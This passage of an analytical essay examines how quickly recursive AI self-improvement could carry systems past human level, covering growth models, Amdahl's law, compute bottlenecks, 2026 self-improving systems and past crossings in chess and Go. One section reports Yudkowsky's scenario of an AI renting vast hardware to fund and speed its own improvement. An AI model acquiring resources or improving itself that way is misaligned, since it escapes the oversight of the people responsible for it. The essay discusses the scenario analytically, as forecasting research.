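With f(A) = A² and a start of 1, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but it has no asymptote, because each round adds a finite amount and the total stays finite after any number of rounds. Ord shows that the same is true of every function f. This includes f(A) = e^A, which makes capability grow as a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller each round.

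The length of a round also affects the time to a more modest level. With r = 2 and k = 1 per year, the continuous equation gave one year for a thousandfold gain. If a round takes a year, the AI needs four years, as the sequence above shows. If a round takes three months and adds a quarter as much, the AI needs eight rounds, or two years. Two forecasters who agree on k and r could therefore predict times that differ by a factor of four.

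Rounds needn't all take the same time, however. Ord calls the time that round n takes its generation time, T(n), and proves that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if two things are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. Capability grows without limit as the rounds go on.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it, because infinitely many of them fit into one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit, although very slowly.

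Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the generation time shrinks as 1/n, and each round multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability grows astronomically fast but never becomes infinite in finite time. If instead the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to capability, the gains get smaller each round, but capability does become infinite in finite time.

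However large the gains per round, progress can't reach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord thinks it very likely that generation time has a minimum above zero. Some loops, such as redesigning the software around a fixed model, might take only seconds, but they affect a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would probably soon run out of improvements.

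A falling doubling time isn't enough either. In the A² sequence with year-long rounds, the first doubling takes a year. In the fifth round, capability grows 1,807-fold, an average of one doubling every 34 days. The doubling time approaches zero, but each round still takes a year.

A minimum generation time may make little difference to how long an AI takes to pass from human-level to superhuman intelligence. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a model in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the model reaches infinity after four years. A thousandfold gain takes almost the full four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, it would take five years and three months. The minimum makes a big difference after that, because the next thousandfold gain takes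 two and a half years, whereas without the minimum the model reaches infinity in another day and a half.

### Growth that slows down, and how to measure it

Ord expects such limits to divide an intelligence explosion into phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AIs take over the research, each round gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, if each round still improves capability by the same proportion. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. Eventually capability levels off, perhaps because the hardware or training data can't support further gains, and possibly well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

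A commenter on LessWrong had described one such ceiling, arguing that software performance is a kind of efficiency, so a program that is already 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Another commenter replied that newer algorithms often solve the same scientific problem a thousand times faster, and that the first general AI would probably have plenty of inefficient algorithms to replace. A ceiling a thousand times above the starting level would hardly slow an AI before it surpassed human researchers.

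The values of k and r also depend on how one measures capability. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly over time, but a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. Strength has therefore grown exponentially, so r is 0 for ratings and 1 for strength. Ord finds that the condition for an asymptote is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

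But some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. An AI's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, which only means its success rate is 100%. Ord thinks the widely used time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, are somewhat like this. They measure how long a task an AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test but could still be worse than people at other things.

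Even with a good measure of capability, an approaching asymptote would be hard to recognise. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise a thousandfold in about a year but never reach infinity, although its accelerating growth may look like the r > 1 rows of the table. A company with only those three months of figures couldn't tell which curve it was on, even by measuring r over that stretch, because whether growth blows up depends on the whole curve. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

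He warns against taking the lack of an asymptote as reassurance. Even if automation only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. In the table's example with r = 1, the thousandfold gain would then take about eight months instead of 6.9 years.

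## How long one round of self-improvement takes

Phil Goetz also objected, without relying on growth equations, to the idea that an AI could pass from human-level to superhuman intelligence in days. He told Yudkowsky in 2008 that the AI "is tied up with the human timescale at the start", because people would do the early work of improving it and would build its parts. His objection covers only the first year or decade, but an AI would probably pass the human level during that time.

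Yudkowsky often pictured an AI rewriting its own source code, which takes little time once the AI knows what to write. Another reader in the same discussion expected the code to be small and already well optimised, and thought the mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients. Today's language models fit that description, since most of what they can do comes from their weights. A better design therefore usually requires a new training run, which takes time however clever the designer is.

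### The steps of a round

To get from one model to a better one, a company has to go through roughly these steps:

| Step | Effect of faster thinking | What the step still waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Have an idea | Shortens it a lot | Results of earlier experiments |
| Write the code | Shortens it a lot | Very little |
| Run experiments | Fewer and better-chosen experiments | Chips |
| Train the new model | More efficient methods | Chips, electricity, data |
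| Test it | Quicker analysis of results | The model's own running time, trials with people |
| Deploy it | Little | Safety reviews, customers, sometimes regulators |

How long a round takes depends on what the AI is improving. Ord estimates seconds for changes to the software around a model and months for a better way of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text), with other improvements in between. A successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades.

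Released models give a rough idea of the current pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The paper appeared in September 2026, so Anthropic gained at least one point about every five weeks on average. A single round can take much longer than five weeks, because a large company works on several models at once.

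This is hard for outsiders to break down further. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that the leading AI companies don't systematically report how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement came from an AI's ideas.

Experiments seem to use most of an AI company's chips. Epoch estimated that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went into the final training runs of its models. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released model. If AIs came up with ideas a hundred times as fast but the company had the same number of chips, most of those ideas would have to wait to be tested.

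The reader who expected learned coefficients had also raised this point. He thought an AI would have to test its hypotheses, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example of what testing can involve. Someone replied that Yudkowsky did expect an AI to need observations, but thought people greatly overestimated how many. That is reasonable, but even if an AI that chose its experiments well needed only a tenth as many, it would still have to wait for those.

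### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that anyone can gain by speeding up part of a process. If a share s of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes N times as fast, a round that used to take a time T now takes

T × (s + (1 − s)/N)

For a round that takes six months at human speed, this gives:

| Speedup of the rest | Half can't be sped up | A tenth can't | A hundredth can't |
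|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 days | 35 days | 20 days |
| 100 times | 92 days | 20 days | 3.6 days |
| 1,000 times | 91 days | 18 days | 2.0 days |
| No limit | 91 days | 18 days | 1.8 days |

If a tenth of the round can't be sped up, the round takes at least about 18 days, however fast the AI thinks. Going from 100 times human speed to 1,000 times saves less than two days. Estimates of how fast a machine thinks compared with a brain differ by several orders of magnitude, but that disagreement matters much less if even a small part of each round has to wait for something else.

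The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same arithmetic in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can go faster and the rest can't, the algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but the arithmetic only limits the speed of each round. A company that went from six-month rounds to 18-day ones would still be improving its AI extremely quickly.

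The limit is a serious problem for a crossing in less than a week, though. Suppose the crossing takes a thousandfold gain in capability and each round doubles capability. The AI then needs ten rounds, which take six months at 18 days each. Ten rounds fit into a week only if each takes no more than 17 hours, which means that at most about 0.4% of the work in an original six-month round could be impossible to speed up.

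But the share that resists needn't stay the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of research tasks that only people can do as shrinking as AI technology improves. If the 18 days halved with every round, any number of rounds would fit into about 36 days. However, the model covers only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and expressly leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments. Those shortages might not shrink in the same way, because an AI that has learned to do a person's job still needs some chips.

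### Rounds that need no training run

The best way to avoid the limit described by Amdahl's law is to skip the slow steps. Developers usually run a language model inside other software that gives it instructions, tools and a memory. An AI can rewrite that software and try the new version immediately, without changing the model's weights.

Several AI systems improved themselves in 2026. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes AIDE², which worked for eight days without human help and found seven improvements to its own software, or about one every 27 hours. Another system, ELITE, raised a score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%. Neither system changed the underlying model.

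These rounds are short enough for a crossing in days or weeks, but it is unclear whether each one makes the next more productive. A second overview on the same site, 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), reports that AIDE²'s improvements also helped on tasks it hadn't seen before, but that nobody had shown the improved version to be better at making improvements. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), is slightly more positive. It found that some systems had improved how they produce later updates, in limited settings, but that no study had established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

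There is also some evidence that AIs can change their weights without a full training run. According to 虎嗅网, a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly in an experiment called Self-Rewriting. It improved over eight successive rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on new mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

Even a round without training includes a testing step. In one study that 虎嗅网 cites, checking whether a change had helped accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the total cost. If time divides the same way as cost, a round would shorten by at most about a quarter even if every other step were instantaneous. Checking is hard to skip because an AI that doesn't test its changes will sometimes keep harmful ones and use them in the next round.

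Training also gets faster as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues mention that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. A run that took a week in 2019 would take about a quarter of an hour on the same chips. Companies have mostly used such savings to train better models instead of finishing sooner, which may be why training runs haven't shrunk to minutes. An AI improving itself could use the savings to shorten its training runs, but each round would then bring a smaller gain.

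AI researchers can also test many ideas on small models first. A company can run a thousand experiments, each a thousandth the size of a full training run, with the compute of one full run, but the results don't always carry over to the full size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining was a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Some of the best improvements therefore hardly show up in small experiments.

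### Adding hardware

Yudkowsky argued that if an AI's self-improvement was held up by a lack of chips, it could get more of them. He contrasted a 5,000-fold expansion of hardware in five minutes with the roughly five million years human ancestors took to grow brains five times as large. If the AI found a service with almost unlimited demand, it could rent a huge number of machines, using half to pay the bills and half to improve itself, without having to break into anyone's computers.

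This is a better reply to Goetz than faster thinking, because extra chips shorten experiments and training runs, which faster thinking can't do. Something like it has already happened on a smaller scale. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could move chips from other research, so it didn't have to build anything.

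A company can't repeat that for long. If AI coders now use more than 1% of OpenAI's research computing, their share can't grow another 100-fold. After that, growth depends on the supply of chips. Epoch estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and at that rate a 5,000-fold increase takes about seven years. An AI on a small cluster could still expand that much in minutes by taking or renting existing chips, but an AI that needs a sizeable share of the world's chips to reach human level couldn't. The leading companies' models are closer to the second case than to the thousand processors in one of Yudkowsky's examples.

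Making new chips depends on the parts of the economy that Goetz had in mind. Thorstad lists mining, factory construction, specialised equipment and power generation, and doesn't find it plausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. People can also refuse to have data centres built near them. The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, counted at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

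### Whether scarce computing power would block a software-only explosion

If chips are slow to arrive, a very fast transition from human-level to superhuman intelligence has to come from software alone. In this scenario, called a software-only intelligence explosion, AIs keep improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware. Whether it can happen depends partly on how well extra thinking makes up for a shortage of chips.

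Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so a company with enough researchers can make progress without adding chips. When it is below 1 they are complements, like drivers and lorries, and extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. Suppose a company gets 10,000 times as many equally good AI researchers but no more chips, and the two inputs start out equally important. In the standard formula, its research effort grows as follows:

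| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 100 times |
| 2.58 | About 3,200 times |

The first and last values of σ are roughly the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). The paper compares what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek each spent on staff and on computing between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper and wages rose. Staff and computing are substitutes if companies respond to a change in their relative prices by shifting more than proportionally towards the cheaper one. Whitfill and Wu found that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with 2.58% more computing per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

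They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's best AI model. The best models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

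The same data thus support both sides, and they are weak. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing as its final training runs, although it defines the categories differently. If the ratio stayed constant, its exact value wouldn't affect σ. But if it changed much over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

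Even with a high σ, an explosion requires that ideas not get harder to find too quickly, and Whitfill and Wu consider the evidence on this mixed. With a low σ, ideas would have to get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any AI. They find this fairly implausible.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined training time in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. As Ord describes it, they considered an AI that slightly speeds up the training and running of its successor, which does the same for the next one. Each round is then shorter than the last, even on the same chips, because the chips do more useful work as the software improves. They didn't claim that this could continue forever.

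Gundlach's finding about large and small models supports the opposite conclusion. If the best algorithms only help in larger training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips will eventually stop benefiting from new algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their companies kept giving them more chips, so nobody had much reason to look for algorithms that help without more chips. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for them.

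Whitfill and Wu both helped write that later paper, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. This would be expensive, so it also suggests asking research managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

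### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad would expect improvements to become harder to find even if chips were plentiful. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but maintaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as at the start.

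He argues that this comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AIs won't remove it. Each round of self-improvement would then need more research than the last to achieve the same gain. He thinks a small loss of productivity in each round would grow into a very large one over many rounds.

Ideas do get harder to find with each round, but the AI also gets better at research. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. If an AI became twice as productive a researcher with every doubling, each round would take a little over half as long as the previous one, even with 15% more work to do. Ideas would have to get harder to find much faster than they did in chipmaking to cancel out that gain.

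Thorstad replies that doubling a computer's capacity doesn't double its intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, the gains look linear because the survey measured ratings instead of playing strength. His broader point still holds, because nobody has shown that a model with twice the score on a benchmark does research twice as fast.

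He also concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. If superhuman means only clearly smarter than any person, an AI might get there in a few rounds of self-improvement, which would leave less time for ideas to run out.

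### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. They multiply three quantities:

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. They estimate that both tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
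- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. Whenever algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, a model gains around 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is greater than 1. For that to happen with the first two values, each point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

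Cunningham and colleagues could make only a rough estimate of the third quantity, because there is almost no direct evidence about it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a company survey that they were about four times as productive with Claude. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

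The estimate is sensitive to the first quantity, however. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year. Using ten instead of three lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than estimated, because OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards AI coders suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues say that the feedback appears to be getting stronger and that a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future remains possible.

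Most of the other figures also come from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code in May 2026. Google reported that AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but according to 虎嗅网, only 11.9% of the proposed changes went through with little human interaction. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on an internal index of research skills relevant to self-improvement, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. 虎嗅网 points out that OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or their weights, so outsiders can't tell what a score of 100% would mean. The personal blog *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2026 that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. He gave no durations there.

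One outside test, described in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, shows which steps AIs can take over. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 for each. The agents read the literature, set up the hardware and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they had trouble deciding which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and noticing when an approach had failed. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

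This test was small, and companies have released stronger models since. But the weakness it revealed matters a lot when chips are scarce, because an agent that writes code in minutes and then uses a week of computing time on a bad idea hasn't shortened the round. Sarma and colleagues likewise found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

The most direct estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's November 2026 report. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public and redacted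 the evidence METR considered most useful, so other researchers can't check the estimate properly.

If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone sped up progress about 1.8-fold. By Amdahl's law, engineers working four times as fast would produce that speedup if their work had taken up about 59% of each round. The fourfold figure and METR's estimate are therefore compatible, since the other 41% could have been spent waiting for chips and results. At twice the old pace, six months of progress takes three months. Cutting that to a week would require a further 13-fold speedup, but if the other 41% can't be shortened, faster engineering alone can't cut it below about ten weeks.

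## How long past crossings of the human range took

Machines have already gone from beginner to champion level at several particular tasks, and researchers have tried to date each stage. The log-uniform prior leaves out this evidence. People did the research in all these cases, so the dates can't show how quickly an AI would improve itself. But they do test an assumption behind many arguments for a very fast crossing, which is that human abilities cover only a narrow range.

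Yudkowsky has long defended that assumption. He thinks most people imagine the village idiot and Einstein far apart on the scale of intelligence, whereas he places them almost at the same point, with most of the scale below them both. An AI that had reached the village idiot's level would then have almost no distance left before it passed Einstein. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post, explains that this matters for safety because the width of the human range determines how long people have between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to be an existential danger.

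### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected dates for a handful of tasks. It measures the crossing time for each task from the year when a program first performed as well as a human beginner to the year when one first matched or beat the best people.

Chess has the best records, because players and programs both have Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800 and the highest human rating ever at 2,882. By its dates, programs took 49 years to cross that range, from 1957, when one graph shows a program at about 800, to 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2,902. The start date could be wrong by several years, because the graph gives no source for its early figures and another graph shows a machine above 1,000 by about 1950. The end date is more certain,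 since *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* has a program passing human levels in 2005. It rates the best program of 1984 at 1,631, a little above an average player, so the upper part of the range took just over twenty years.

The dates for draughts are less certain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television in 1956. It is unclear exactly how well it played, though the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer later wrote that it could easily beat novices. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook took the title without beating him.

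*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with people who write programs to play the video game. They said that a program could probably beat a new player as soon as StarCraft came out in 1998. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in 2018, but he ranked about 13th that year, so this crossing does not reach the level of the champion. The match was also in StarCraft II, a later game in the series.

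Programs crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner's score at a 19% error rate, the median for five people who tried the test themselves. The score for a trained person was 5.1%, from the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. A program beat the untrained people in 2012, with 15.3% errors, and another beat the annotator in 2015, with 4.5%.

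The following table adds the time between the first attempt at each task and beginner level:

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 49 years (1957 to 2006) |
| English draughts | 4 or 5 years | 38 years (1956 to 1994) |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 20 years (1998 to 2018) |
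| ImageNet | at least 14 years | 3 years (2012 to 2015) |

ImageNet is the only case where the figure in the last column is much smaller than the other, as we would expect if the human range were narrow compared with the distance below it. In the games, programs reached beginner level quickly and then took decades to reach the top human level.

Two things weaken this result. Timing for each game starts with the first program that tried to play it, which leaves out the work of inventing computers. The first complete chess program may have played like a beginner straight away, but nobody could have written it in 1900. Also, the human range on ImageNet is narrow partly because few people practise sorting photographs into a thousand categories. The top of the range is one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures. If people had competed at it from childhood, as they do at chess, the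 best of them might have stayed ahead of AI for longer.

Practice accounts for a large part of the human range in the games too. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that AI takes "on the order of decades" to cross the human range in narrow skills, but that general intelligence might be different, for example because training affects it less. An AI would have less far to go if it only had to cross the range of natural talent, meaning the differences among people who had all studied equally hard.

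AI can also beat people on a benchmark well before it does so in practice. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed object recognition models in real applications nine years after models passed them on ImageNet. The results can differ partly because nobody controls for the difficulty of the test images.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, has a similar history. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with ophthalmologists, who on average detect 82% of cases and correctly clear 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, detected 88.4% of cases but cleared only 83.5% of healthy eyes. In 2016 a Google program reached 97.5% and 93.4%, which put it level with the doctors. Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, though these two programs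 are twenty years apart. Not all commercial programs perform as well as Google's. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven systems on more than 300,000 images from American veterans, in which the systems detected between 51% and 86% of cases and most did no better than human graders.

### Similar brains

Human brains also give a reason, independent of games, to think the range is narrow. They all have nearly the same design, so it seems that a designer who could build a slow-witted one could build a brilliant one with very little extra work.

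Grace (2015) disputes this reasoning in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look the same, though some can barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. An inventor whose own car is nearly as fast as the slowest of them shouldn't expect to catch up with the others soon. Mending a broken rocket car takes an afternoon because its rocket has already been designed, whereas the inventor still has to design one. If many differences in intelligence come from harmful mutations, a less intelligent person may likewise have a slightly damaged copy of an excellent design, while an AI at the same level has a worse design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of the dead long ago and did not quickly reach the level of the living.

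Her argument removes a reason to think the range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) accepts that mutations may explain why people differ, but still finds too much unexplained because the difference between a mouse and an average person looks immeasurably greater than the one between an average person and Einstein. AI Impacts responds with measurements of output, such as a 1957 study of laboratories in which the best researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. But nobody has a scale that includes both mice and people, so it is hard to say whether a factor of ten is a large part of the distance from a mouse to Einstein.

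### Go in thirty years, a week and three days

Go is the case both sides cite. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that the crossing took more than thirty years. Programs were already beating beginners by 1987, and she chose 2017 as the end because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May of that year. Three games don't prove that AlphaGo was the better player overall, but a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The October version would therefore have been at least Ke Jie's equal if the May version could win just 11% of its games against him.

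In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that people had thought such a result was at least a decade away. Fan Hui ranked only 663rd in the world, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo wins game one against world Go champion*. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had dominated the game for ten years, by four games to one.

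During that match, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that there had been a time when AIs were roughly as good as the best human players, and "it was a week in late January". He argued, as he had in 2008, that human-level skill is a small part of the range of possible skill, so an AI is nearly always far below it or far above it. DeepMind had set the match date in advance, and he thought it would have been an odd coincidence if AlphaGo had by then improved just enough to be evenly matched with Lee. He had said early on that a narrow win for either player would surprise him most.

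AlphaGo played no public matches that January, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he chose the week, but ratings that DeepMind later published allow a rough check. Colyer (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gives 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui and 3,739 for the one that beat Lee. That is a gain of 595 points in about 22 weeks, or 27 points a week if progress was steady. Winning four games out of five suggests a lead of about 240 points, which AlphaGo would have needed nine weeks to build at that rate. It would therefore have been level with Lee in early January. Five games are far too few to fix the date, so Yudkowsky's guess is reasonable.

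The "week" is more doubtful, because a gain of 27 points raises a player's chance of beating a fixed opponent from 50% to only 54%. Going from winning one game in four to winning three in four takes about 400 points, or 15 weeks at AlphaGo's pace. So AlphaGo and Lee were almost exactly equal for about a week, but for three or four months either could plausibly have beaten the other.

Yudkowsky became less sure when Lee won the fourth game, and added a note to his post saying that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written. He coined the term "Kasparov Window" for the period in which a machine is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit, and thought this window might generally be wider than he had believed. Chess supports that view, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, nine years before the date AI Impacts gives for chess programs overtaking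 the highest human rating. Part of that gap arose because Deep Blue was a supercomputer, while the programs on the rating list ran on ordinary machines.

Grace's figure of more than thirty years and Yudkowsky's figure of a week can both be correct, because Grace measured the whole range from beginner to champion, while Yudkowsky measured only the moment of passing the champion.

AlphaGo also improved unusually fast. Between 1984 and 2006 the best chess programs gained about 58 Elo points a year, so they took nearly six months to gain the 27 points that AlphaGo gained in a week. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis 2017) shows the earlier Go program Crazy Stone at about 1,900, some 1,200 points below the first AlphaGo. A team had found a much better method, and Go programs crossed the last part of the human range at the new pace. If general AI improves through jumps of this kind, the width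 of the whole human range is a poor guide to how long the last part will take.

Yudkowsky also counted AlphaGo as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, because one company with an important idea leapt ahead of everyone else without needing to trade parts with the firms that sold Go programs. But Go was a small field, and a company can leap ahead more easily where its rivals have spent little. AI companies now compete to build general systems with hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

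AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range much faster in 2017. It started with only the rules of Go and played at random. It learned from games against itself, and each improved version produced better games for the next one to learn from. Colyer describes a game played after 19 hours of training that already showed the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

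The program thus crossed the whole human range, from complete novice to far above the champion, in less than a week. Yudkowsky has since repeated, from memory, an estimate that it was at human level for about half an hour. This crossing is probably the best measured support for his 2008 claim, and it shows that nothing about the human range itself forces a machine to progress through it slowly.

Grace's thirty years include the research that led to a program like AlphaGo Zero, while the three days include only its training. The self-improvement was also limited, since the program got better at Go but not at designing Go programs, and it kept the learning method DeepMind's researchers had given it. Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because the rules determine who won each game and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside it. An AI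 that improves by doing research has to wait for its experiments. If it could learn research as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, one training run might make it better than every human researcher, but it would need a similarly quick and reliable way to tell good research from bad.

### General systems since 2023

Two measures track how fast language models have improved at the many kinds of work they do. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May it had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

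The time horizon doubled at least eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, or once every four and a half months. The pace has probably risen. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months. A more exact estimate is hard to make because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

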